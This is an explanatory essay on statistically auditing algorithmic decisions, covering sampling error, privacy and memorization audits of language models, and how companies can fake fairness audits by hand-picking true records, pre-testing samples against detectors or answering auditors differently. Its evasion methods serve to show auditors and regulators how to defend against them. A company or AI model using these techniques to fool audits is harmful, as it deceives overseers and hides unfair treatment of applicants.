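Sampling error can leave a verdict in doubt even when the dataset is large. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited three kinds of model on public records of income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission, with roughly 20,000 to 76,000 test records per task. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest group values, and included any group with at least 100 records. At a tolerance of 0.05, 17 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts were uncertain because the 95% interval for the gap contained 0.05.

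### The burden of proof

When the interval contains the limit, the auditor still has to report a result. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong. They compare this to a legal presumption. The auditor has the burden of proof if it presumes that the lender complies, and the lender has it if the auditor presumes a breach.

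An auditor can fail a lender that complies or pass one that does not. With a fixed amount of data, making one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely. The table shows this trade-off for 200 people per group, approval rates near one half and a tolerance of 0.05.

| How the auditor decides | Chance that a lender with no gap passes | Chance that a lender with a gap of 0.10 passes |
|---|---|---|
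| Pass if the gap in the sample is at most 0.05 | 68% | 16% |
| Presume compliance, and fail only if the whole interval lies outside ±0.05 | over 99% | 83% |
| Presume a breach, and pass only if the whole interval lies within ±0.05 | 0% | 0% |

The same answers from the same model can therefore pass or fail an audit depending on the presumption, so readers cannot fully understand what "passed" means unless the audit report states that presumption.

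The presumption also affects how much evidence companies want to hand over. When an auditor presumes compliance, a smaller sample makes it easier for a lender in breach to pass. Cen and Alur note that under this presumption New York's Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to release as little historical data as possible. Presuming a breach gives them a reason to release more, but it is hard on small companies. A lender with 300 applicants a year could treat everyone equally and never pass.

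Local Law 144 also asks for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that a test result can be significant evidence only against the null hypothesis, never for it. If the auditor takes compliance as the null hypothesis and the hiring tool does comply, more data will not produce significant evidence that it complies.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) prefer that auditors report the interval and leave the verdict for later. Reporting the interval is a sensible minimum for any published audit, because readers can then apply either presumption.

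These error rates apply to a single audit. Suppose a lender with a true gap of 0.10 fails under the simplest rule in the table, makes changes that do not help, and asks for a new audit. It has a 16% chance of passing each time, so it has a 57% chance of passing at least one of five audits. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits weaken the statistical guarantees even when each uses fresh data, and that reusing the same data weakens them further.

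### Small and overlapping groups

The size of the smaller group largely determines the width of the interval, so adding applicants from the larger group hardly narrows it. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 applications, the lender approves about half, and the auditor compares one group with everyone else. If the group has 200 members, the interval is about ±0.07. For the 100 women among them it is ±0.10, and for the 30 women over age 50 it is ±0.18.

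Equal approval rates for large groups can hide unequal rates where those groups overlap, so auditors have to compare the overlaps too. Suppose a lender approves every man in group A and every woman in group B, and refuses everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, groups A and B each have an approval rate of 50%, and so do men and women. An audit that compared only A with B and men with women would find no gap, even though the lender refused every woman in group A and every man in group B.

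If a group is too small, a statistical test can't show that it does worse than everyone else. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated these "resolution limits" in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the test detects a disadvantage, because 8 or more would occur about 5.5% of the time even under equal treatment. If the lender refuses 90% of all applicants, even a group whose members were all refused must have at least 35 members. Under equal treatment, all 35 would still be refused 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ = 0.025).

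Ignoring sampling error gives erratic results for small groups. When Ferrara and colleagues applied a fixed threshold of 0.1 to 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, one small group exceeded it in about half of them. Their own test gave the same result in every split.

Their test has a drawback for regulators, though, because it checks whether the gap is exactly zero. With a million applicants in each group, it would flag a gap of 0.002 that few regulators would care about, while with 10 it might miss a huge one. An auditor who wants to enforce a tolerance of 0.05 has to test whether the gap exceeds 0.05.

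Checking many groups also produces false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) examined COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. If an auditor tested each of these groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about three would look suspicious even if the program treated everyone alike.

Cherian and Candès separate certifying groups from flagging them for further investigation. To certify groups, the auditor computes bounds that hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence, which makes each bound wider. To flag groups, the auditor accepts that a limited share of the flags, 10% in the COMPAS example, will be wrong. Cherian and Candès use the weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of fairness.

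More data on small groups would help with both tasks, but a company may fear what the data will show. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures, based on hypothesis tests, that reward companies for collecting more data, but acknowledges that extremely small groups remain a problem.

### Why a fail proves more than a pass

Some rules allow no exceptions. Suppose the law forbids the lender from deciding differently on two applications that are identical except for the applicant's group. The auditor submits pairs of such applications. If the model approves one and refuses the other, that pair proves a breach, however the auditor found it.

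A clean result proves much less. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs show no difference, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs would show one. (If exactly 0.3% did, a sample of 1,000 pairs would still come back clean 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.) A lender with 100,000 applicants a year could therefore still commit almost 300 breaches a year.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in tests of whether an AI system is reliable. Finding a type of case on which the system does badly proves that it is unreliable, but a system that passes a set of targeted tests may still be unreliable.

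The demographic parity gap is different because it is an average. No single refusal can prove a breach, so an auditor needs statistics to decide whether the lender passes or fails. With a large enough sample, a pass shows that the average gap is small. It does not protect any particular applicant, since a lender can have equal approval rates and still make absurd decisions about individuals.

### What a pass leaves open

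Even a precise estimate covers only one measure of fairness. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay, and the lender approves 500 in each group. In group A it chooses carefully, and 450 of those approved would repay. In group B it chooses at random, and only 250 would. The demographic parity gap is zero, but an applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

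A pass also covers only the population that the sample represents. Auditors can use statistical tests to partly check whether the sample represents a given population. Suppose the model approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups. In a city where half of each group are high earners, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. If the lender opens a branch where only 30% of group B are high earners, group B's rate there is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. If half of group A are high earners there too, the gap between the groups is 12 percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed.

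This happens with real data too. Two of the datasets Zhang and Chu used come from a survey of Californians, which includes weights to correct for some kinds of people being more likely to appear in it. Applying the weights changed 4 of 96 verdicts.

A new version of the model needs a new audit, and sometimes a new way of running the old version does too. Zhang and Chu used a language model with 24 billion parameters to classify 20,000 people as employed or not. At standard precision, the gap between men and women was 0.0567, which fails an audit with a tolerance of 0.05. When they ran the same model with 8-bit numbers, as companies often do, the gap fell to 0.0417, which passes.

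The 8-bit version was not clearly fairer. It classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, its gap rose to 0.0541. The original result was also uncertain, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.070. Smaller changes, to the arithmetic alone with the model's stored numbers intact, altered at most 0.065% of this model's decisions on any task and none of its verdicts. So this is mainly a concern for results close to the limit.

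Finally, people may change the model's decisions before they reach applicants. If the model approves half of each group, but loan officers overturn a fifth of the approvals in group B and none in group A, the final approval rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B. An audit of the model alone would miss that gap of 0.10. Cen and Alur point out that the rules for Local Law 144 do not specify whether an audit covers only the hiring tool or the whole decision process.

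### Choosing queries as the answers come in

Queries can be expensive, particularly when the auditor pays for each one or an expert has to judge each answer. An auditor can save money by sending queries one at a time and using the answers so far to choose the next one.

Hartmann and colleagues developed BAFA, a method of this kind for language models that give scores. It measures the difference in a model's AUC between groups. The AUC for a group is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case in that group, such as a hateful comment, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

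The auditor needs a pool of cases whose groups and correct answers are known. The auditor queries the model on a small, varied selection of these cases, then trains two much smaller language models to imitate it. Both imitations must come close to every score the auditor has seen. Within that limit, the auditor trains one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest, which gives an interval for the true gap. The auditor then queries the model on the cases where the imitations disagree most, retrains both imitations, and repeats until the interval is narrow enough.

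Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random within each group. They ran the test 20 times on each of two models, with a pool of about 50,000 cases for each. One was a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased to have a gap of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies and had a gap of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women.

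| Audited model | Target for the average error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving is large when the auditor needs a precise answer and modest otherwise. The estimate of the largest saving is the least certain, because the 95% interval for the 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. On GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

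A real auditor would also find it harder to know when to stop, because the researchers could compare each estimate with the true gap, while an auditor has only the interval from the two imitations. For the hate speech detector, that interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. It contained the true gap less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitated less well. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee in such cases. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing power, which makes the method harder to use for the charities and journalists it is meant to help.

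Choosing queries adaptively also helps test whether an online service runs the language model it advertises. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), it cut the number of queries in such tests by up to 61%. If an auditor can narrow the interval for every model that fits the answers, the audit also becomes manipulation-proof, which matters if the company might later switch models.

An auditor may look for failures instead of estimating an average. If they repeat an ordinary significance test after every query and stop at the first significant result, they will eventually fail any system, however good it is. Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the system.

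Suppose a company claims that its system is right at least 90% of the time for every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group, and bets that the next answer will be wrong. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 2/3. If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. Three wrong answers in a row at the start would raise the stake to 64, which is strong evidence against the claim. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 answers.

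The drawback of choosing cases because they look difficult is that the results don't show how well the system does on average. BAFA avoids this problem by using the imitations to fill in the missing answers, so its estimates depend on how good the imitations are. Zhou and colleagues show that finding no failures certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search would eventually have found any failing group above a chosen size. That condition is hard to check for a human team, and the researchers warn against broad claims based on a weak search.

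### Privacy and memorization

Privacy promises are usually about the worst case. If a lender's model reveals one borrower's records, the lender has broken its promise to that borrower, even if everyone else's records are safe.

The strictest common promise is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the usual way to test such a claim. The auditor flips a coin to choose between two datasets that differ in one record, trains a model on the chosen one, and tries to tell from the result which dataset was used.

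If the claim is true, no method of guessing can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over many rounds has shown that ε is at least ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. If the auditor is right only 55% of the time, the result shows only that ε is at least 0.2, either because the claim is true or because the auditor is bad at guessing. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) allows for sampling error by computing a lower bound on ε from confidence intervals for the auditor's error rates, and counts a violation only if that bound exceeds the claimed value.

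Testing a privacy guarantee by attacking the model is worthwhile because errors in the mathematics or the software can make the guarantee wrong, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes. But such tests can only refute a guarantee, not prove it. When one attacker fails, a stronger attacker or one with more background information might still succeed. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) looked for conditions under which one attacker's failure would show that every attacker must fail. It found some for an attacker that uses a simple neural network, but the result depends on how complicated the leak could be and is worked out fully only for a very simple model with idealised data.

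For language models, auditors also disagree about what to measure. Loss-based scores measure how well the model predicts the exact words of a document, often compared with a model that never saw it. Extraction tests measure whether someone who does not know the text can get the model to produce it. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that neither measure limits the other. A model can score as having memorized a text that an attacker has almost no chance of recovering, and another can reveal a text in full even though every loss-based score is exactly what it would have been if the model had never seen that text. More queries would not help an auditor who relies on loss-based scores, because those scores do not measure whether the text can be extracted.

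Che and colleagues then planted secrets in real language models, some with more than a billion parameters, and no single audit they tried caught every leak. In one experiment, they used standard methods to make models forget a secret until a commonly used check no longer detected it. An attacker who knew where to look could still recover the secret every time in three of four cases, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The researchers built these cases deliberately, and the strongest ones require control over how the company trains or serves the model, so the results give little idea of how often an honest company's model leaks this way.

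A successful extraction is evidence of a leak only if the secret was too unpredictable to guess, because otherwise the attacker may have guessed it. In one experiment, guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32% of the planted secrets that Che and colleagues classed as easy to guess, and none of the 39 harder ones.

Unlike these tests, a mathematical proof about the training method can limit the success of every possible attack. Under the simple form of differential privacy, an attacker's chance of naming a secret in one try is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 in 10,000 for a random four-digit code, but 68% for a secret that an outsider could guess one time in four, which is weak protection. Both limits hold only if the company trained the model as it claims, which an auditor who can only send queries cannot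 confirm.

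## When the company supplies the data

Now suppose the lender wants to hide a gap between the groups by choosing which records to give the auditor. It doesn't change its model or invent any records, so each one describes a real applicant and the decision that person received.

Selecting which records to supply can be enough to produce a false pass, because a group measure is an average over the cases the auditor counts. Checking the records one by one won't reveal the selection, since each record is true. New York's audit law openly permits a mild form of this selection by letting employers limit the records to a particular period or region.

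### A false pass from true records

The lender from the first section approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.50. Suppose it has 1,000 past applications from each group and the auditor asks for 50 from each. A random sample would contain about 30 approvals from group A and 15 from group B. The lender instead hands over 24 approvals and 26 refusals from group A, and 20 approvals and 30 refusals from group B. The auditor finds approval rates of 48% and 40%, a ratio of 0.83, and the lender passes a rule that requires at least 0.8.

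A supervisory authority that knows the true rates can test whether chance could explain the difference. For each group, the chi-square test squares the difference between the actual and the expected number of approvals, and divides it by the variance that random sampling produces. The sum for this sample is

(24 − 30)²/(50 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (20 − 15)²/(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.0 + 2.4 = 5.4

With two groups, the test has two degrees of freedom, and only 5% of random samples give a sum above 5.99. The lender's sample stays below that cut-off and passes. If the auditor had asked for 100 people per group, the same approval rates would mean 48 approvals in group A and 40 in group B. The sum would be 10.8, which only about one random sample in 200 exceeds, and the authority would reject the sample.

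The lender can do this without mathematics, by repeatedly drawing random samples on its own computer. With 50 people per group, about one sample in 50 has a ratio of at least 0.8 by chance, and about one in 150 also passes the chi-square test, so the lender will soon find one to submit.

Larger samples leave less room for this. The table gives the highest ratio that the same lender could report without failing the test.

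| People per group | Highest ratio that passes the test |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 |

With 68 or more people per group, no sample from this lender can both reach 0.8 and pass the test. A lender whose true ratio is closer to 0.8 can do both with much larger samples. For example, one that approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a true ratio of 0.75, could reach 0.8 undetected in samples of up to about 2,700 people per group.

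An authority that knows the true approval rates can calculate the true ratio, so it does not need the test to find out whether the lender is unfair. The test helps it decide whether the lender selected the sample, for which the lender is separately liable in the arrangement that Lafargue and colleagues study. Some authorities may know who applied but not what the lender decided. They cannot calculate the true ratio and can only test whether the applicants' incomes, ages and other characteristics match those in the sample.

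### The nearest distribution that passes

A company that wants to avoid detection should change the mix of cases as little as possible. Lafargue and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let Q be the distribution of the company's full records, and let DI(P) be the disparate impact ratio when the cases come from some other distribution P. The company looks for

the P that minimises d(P, Q), subject to DI(P) ≥ 0.8

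and draws the disclosed sample from that P. Here d is a measure of the distance between two distributions. Which one the company minimises depends on how it expects the authority to check the sample.

One choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z)/Q(z) )

where z runs over all possible records. It depends on how much more or less often each record occurs in P than in Q, and ignores whether two records resemble each other. If P contains a record that never occurs in Q, the divergence is infinite. So a company that minimises it will not invent applicants, and will instead include some real ones more often than chance would.

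With the group sizes fixed, the lender's nearest passing distribution by this measure has approval rates of about 51% and 41%. In it, approved applicants from group B appear about a third more often than they should, and refused applicants from group A about a quarter more often. The evidence against the lender grows roughly in proportion to the number of records times the divergence, so doubling the sample doubled the chi-square sum above.

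The Wasserstein distance does account for how similar records are. It measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many records move and how far. Replacing an applicant who earns $30,000 with one who earns $30,500 adds little to the distance, while replacing them with one who earns $90,000 adds a lot. Changing an income by one dollar adds almost nothing, but if the altered record does not exist anywhere in the company's files, it makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite. A company that minimises one distance can therefore be easy to detect with the other.

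### Selecting people near the cut-off

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) introduced the problem of a company that publishes part of its data, with its decisions, as evidence that it is fair. A "detector" then tries to determine whether the company hand-picked the data.

The crude way for a company to select data is to set quotas for approvals and refusals from each group and fill them at random. Someone who knows the population may notice that the ages or postcodes in the sample look odd. Fukuchi and colleagues' method, stealthily biased sampling, meets the same quotas while minimising the sample's Wasserstein distance from the full data.

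Their paper illustrates the difference with an invented lender. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves members of one group above 0.3 and members of the other above 0.5. The approval rates are therefore 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. To show 60% for both groups, the lender needs extra refusals from the first group and extra approvals from the second. The crude method takes the extra refusals from anywhere below 0.3. To keep the Wasserstein distance from the original data as small as possible, the lender instead swaps approved applicants just above 0.3 for refused ones just below it, which hardly changes the distribution of incomes.

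Fukuchi and colleagues had this lender publish 200 of its 1,000 records. The detector compared them with 200 other applicants using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. They even let the detector use the fact that only income affected the decision. Over 100 repetitions, the test flagged the stealthy selection about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest sample. It flagged the crude selection more often when the detector compared incomes within each group.

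This lender could safely show only a 60% approval rate. Its rule tied every decision to income, so a sample with many more approvals would have contained visibly richer people. When the researchers added a random element to the rule, the lender could safely show any rate between 25% and 95%. Two applicants with the same income could now get different decisions, and the lender could publish whichever decision it needed. Real companies probably have similar freedom when their models use information that the authority can't see, since applicants who look alike to the authority may get different decisions.

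They also proved a limit on detection. Toss a coin, show the detector either an honest or a selected sample of K records, and ask which it is. The detector's "advantage" is how far its chance of answering correctly is from one half. For a detector that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test,

advantage ≤ (K/C)^(1/s) × W + a term that vanishes as K grows

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the honest and the selected samples, and C and s describe how evenly the real values are spread. Minimising W therefore also lowers the ceiling on detection. The detector in this theorem knows the true distribution exactly, and Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that realistic detectors, who know less, will do even worse.

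That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem covers only one test, applied to a single number per person, such as income. Other tests may do better.

The two experiments on real data gave the same result as the invented lender. In one, the researchers imagined that the maker of COMPAS wanted to hide the racial difference in its scores. It disclosed 2,000 records chosen from 4,000, and the detector held another 1,278. In the other, they trained models to predict who has a high income, using Adult, a widely used dataset about Americans' incomes. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women in it have a high income, and a model trained on the data learns this difference. The company disclosed 2,000 of 20,000 records, and the detector held 18,842. In both experiments, the selection greatly reduced the gap between the groups. With a suitable share of positive decisions, the disclosed records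 were about as close to the detector's records as a random sample would have been.

In all of these experiments, though, the detector compared only the people, not the decisions about them. The invented lender published about 100 records per group with approval rates of 60%, when the true rates were 70% and 50%. An authority that knew the true rates would get a chi-square sum of 8.8, well above the cut-off. The experiments show that a company can fool someone who knows the distribution of its applicants, but not that it can fool someone who also knows how the model treated them.

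Fukuchi and colleagues tried tests that compare many features at once, but found them too weak to be useful. Their own sampling method was too slow for datasets much larger than 10,000 records unless they split up the work. Yamamoto and Hara (2025) solved this problem in *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* with a version about ten times faster on large datasets, so having many records does not protect an audit if the company chooses which ones to disclose.

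### Seven datasets and seven tests

In experiments by Lafargue and colleagues, the authority has much more information. It holds the company's complete records, including the decisions, and applies seven tests to the disclosed sample. The tests use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the maximum mean discrepancy. Some cover whole records and others only each person's group and decision.

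For most of the tests, the authority draws many random samples from the full records, each the same size as the company's sample, and measures how far each one is from the full records. The company's sample fails a test if it is further away than 95% of the random samples. Failing any one test counts as detection.

The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven datasets, then took the role of the dishonest company and used several methods to find samples that looked fair. They drew 100 samples for each method and target ratio, and kept the fairest one that passed all seven tests. The company disclosed either 10% or 20% of its records, which meant 500 or 1,000 people for the Adult dataset and 2,000 or 4,000 for the others.

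| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income (US survey) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |

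At a threshold of 0.8, the company could fake a passing result on three of the seven datasets. On the other four, it could make the model look somewhat better, but not enough to pass the audit. Faking had almost no effect on the employment and public coverage datasets.

Two of the three successes, survey income and travel time, started fairly close to 0.8 and needed only a small shift. The bank fraud data started at 0.35, but only about 1% of those records have the outcome that the ratio counts. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 such cases, so swapping a few of them changes the ratio a lot but barely changes the sample as a whole. Selected data are therefore most dangerous when a model narrowly breaks the rule or when the decision is rare. A lender at 0.30 that approves plenty of people will struggle to pass by selecting data, although it might still make a serious violation look milder.

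Some of the methods altered records instead of selecting them, and the authority usually caught those. Methods that nudged people's characteristics failed some of the tests on every dataset when they aimed for 0.8. On employment, public coverage and bank fraud, the tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence rejected every sample with altered records, because those records did not occur in the full data. One method changed only the recorded group or decision. It would work only against an auditor who cannot run the model, since anyone who can would notice that the model's answer differs from the one on file. (A company can also make the model itself answer differently during an audit, which calls for other defences.)

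Lafargue and colleagues also tried Fukuchi and colleagues' method against their own seven tests, using the Adult dataset. Of 10,000 samples, 5 passed, all of them 10% samples, and the best had a ratio of 0.47. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the older method always targets equal rates and cannot be set to target a smaller improvement that would be harder to detect. Still, the result confirms that much of the method's earlier success depended on a detector who could not see the decisions.

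Changing the fairness measure does not solve the problem. The researchers adapted their best method to a measure that compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome is positive, and they say the approach works for most measures that average over a group.

A company can also manipulate samples of images. In one experiment, the audited models judged whether people in photographs were attractive, and the audit compared results for faces with and without heavy make-up. The true ratios between the two groups were about 0.35. When the authority checked samples by comparing visual features extracted by a neural network, manipulated 10% samples usually reached a ratio of 0.95 undetected, while 20% samples never reached 0.7.

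### What larger samples and more tests achieve

Lafargue and colleagues say that increasing the sample size is the most effective way to limit manipulation in practice. Their results support this, since the company did worse with the larger sample in every row of the table.

If the sample is a large enough share of the full records, selecting favorable records stops working even without a test. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants per group has to disclose 775 from each. Group A has only 400 refusals, so at least 375 of its disclosed records must be approvals. Group B has only 300 approvals. The best ratio the lender can reach is (300/775)/(375/775) = 0.8, and if it has to disclose more than 775 records per group, it fails. But the auditor then receives the personal data of most of the lender's applicants.

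Adding tests takes fewer resources but, like checking many groups, produces more false alarms. If an authority runs seven independent tests at the 5% level and rejects any sample that fails one, it will flag about 30% of honest companies (1 − 0.95⁷). The rate for the seven tests above is probably lower because they examine the same sample in overlapping ways, but it could still be far above 5%.

The authority can correct for this by raising the threshold for suspicion in each test. With seven independent tests, keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5% would require a significance level of about 0.7% in each. The chi-square cut-off would rise from 5.99 to 9.84, and the lender with a true ratio of 0.50 could then reach 0.8 undetected with up to about 110 people per group, compared with about 67 before.

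Extra tests are worth adding only if they detect different things. When Lafargue and colleagues left out the two tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy, the results barely changed, except that the best undetected ratio for the 20% bank fraud sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Using both the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance was much more useful, because samples designed to look close under the Wasserstein distance often failed the Kullback–Leibler test.

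A worse problem is that a dishonest company can run the tests too. Lafargue and colleagues assume that the company knows which tests the authority uses, which they consider legally realistic. The company can then check each candidate sample and submit only one that passes. In their experiments, when such a sample existed, the company typically found it within about four tries. An honest company submits the first random sample it draws, which may fail by chance. With seven independent tests, 30% of honest companies would fail, while dishonest companies that checked their samples first would all pass.

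Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The tests are still useful because they limit how far a company can move the ratio.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

It is better for the auditor to choose the records. The lender first gives the auditor a numbered list of all its applications, the auditor picks numbers at random, and the lender hands over those records. The list must come first because a lender that knew the numbers in advance could put favorable records in those positions. Sampling error remains, so the lender with a ratio of 0.50 would still pass about 2% of the time with 50 people per group, but it would get only one attempt.

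The EU already requires something close to this for large online platforms. Its rules for audits under the Digital Services Act (EUR-Lex) require auditors to choose the size and method of any sample "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must be representative and reflect relevant changes to the service during the audited period, and the auditor must justify the choice in the report. New York City leaves much more to the company. Under NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), employers provide the historical data.

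Random selection can still fail if the lender claims to have lost some of the chosen records. An auditor who ignores the missing records lets the lender choose which ones to leave out. A cautious auditor assumes the worst about each missing record, counting those from group A as approvals and those from group B as refusals, which also gives the lender a good reason to find them.

The auditor should also draw the sample only after the company has settled on a model. Lafargue and colleagues found that retraining the same kind of model with a different random starting point sometimes changed the disparate impact ratio by more than 0.1. A company that already knew the audit set could train many models and keep the one that happened to look fairest on those cases.

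*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines this kind of cherry-picking. If a company edits a model's parameters by hand, an auditor who has the code and training data can discover the edit. If the company instead trains many models and discloses only the one it likes, the auditor can rerun the code and reproduce that model without seeing any sign of the selection. The paper suggests that companies register in advance how they will choose a model, so that the auditor can check whether the disclosed model came from that plan.

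### When the full records are incomplete

All of these remedies assume that the authority or the auditor can access the company's full records. If the company has already removed inconvenient cases, a random sample of the remaining records will still pass every test of representativeness, and a calculation on the whole remaining dataset won't reveal the removal either.

Facebook did something similar by accident when it gave Social Science One, a research group, a huge dataset on how people used links on its site. In September 2021 it admitted that the American data left out everyone without detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. Researchers had been using the data for two years (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Testing within the dataset had not revealed the error. Fabio Giglietto of the University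 of Urbino discovered it by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published separately about its most popular posts.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) calculated the effect of the omission in an addendum to their earlier study of the dataset. They had estimated from the flawed data that fake news received 10% of clicks on links in December 2018, and the corrected data lowered that figure to 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt at fairwashing.

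A restriction that Facebook had disclosed mattered more. The dataset covered only links shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other material to reach that threshold. In independent data from the research firm Nielsen, fake news made up 2.5% of all clicks from Facebook but 7% of clicks on links that met it. An auditor should therefore ask how the company built its full dataset, even when nobody suspects the company of hiding anything.

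A lender could do the same thing on purpose. To raise its ratio from 0.50 to 0.8 by deleting only refused applicants from group B, it would have to remove 375 of the 700, leaving 300 approvals among 625 people, or 48%. Deleting that many records is risky. If the auditor knows of just five refused applicants from group B, perhaps because they complained, the chance that all five are still in the records is about 2% (325/700 to the fifth power). The lender could protect itself by keeping everyone who had complained, so the auditor would do better to submit test applications and check later whether they appear. The auditor can also compare the number of applications with totals from elsewhere, such as the lender's accounts or a credit bureau's log of enquiries, much as Giglietto did with Facebook's published figures.

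The EU's audit rules count omissions, intentional or not, as misstatements, and require auditors to assess the risk of missing them. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company has not changed its data since committing to them, but not that the data were complete at the time.

An auditor could test the model on its own cases instead of the company's records. The company could then no longer select the data, but it would still control the model's answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that if the auditor relies on a public dataset, a company can easily use those answers to fool the auditor.

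## When the company answers the auditor differently

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The official test followed a fixed procedure, so the software could recognise it. The software used signals including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, according to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The EPA then wrote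 to carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices (Fleet Maintenance, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*).

A lender can do the same if it can tell the auditor's queries from its customers' applications. That is often easy, because the auditor has announced the audit and may send all the queries in one batch. Godinot calls an audit manipulated if the auditor and the users would get different answers for at least one input. This definition doesn't require intent. He cites researchers who found that TikTok's data service for researchers lacked some videos that were on the website and greatly understated how many people had engaged with other videos, but he doesn't say why the data differed.

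Reuters described a subtler case in December 2025, based on internal Meta documents, in an article that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 it realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to test how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. By the end they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta had estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It later compiled keyword lists for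 other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

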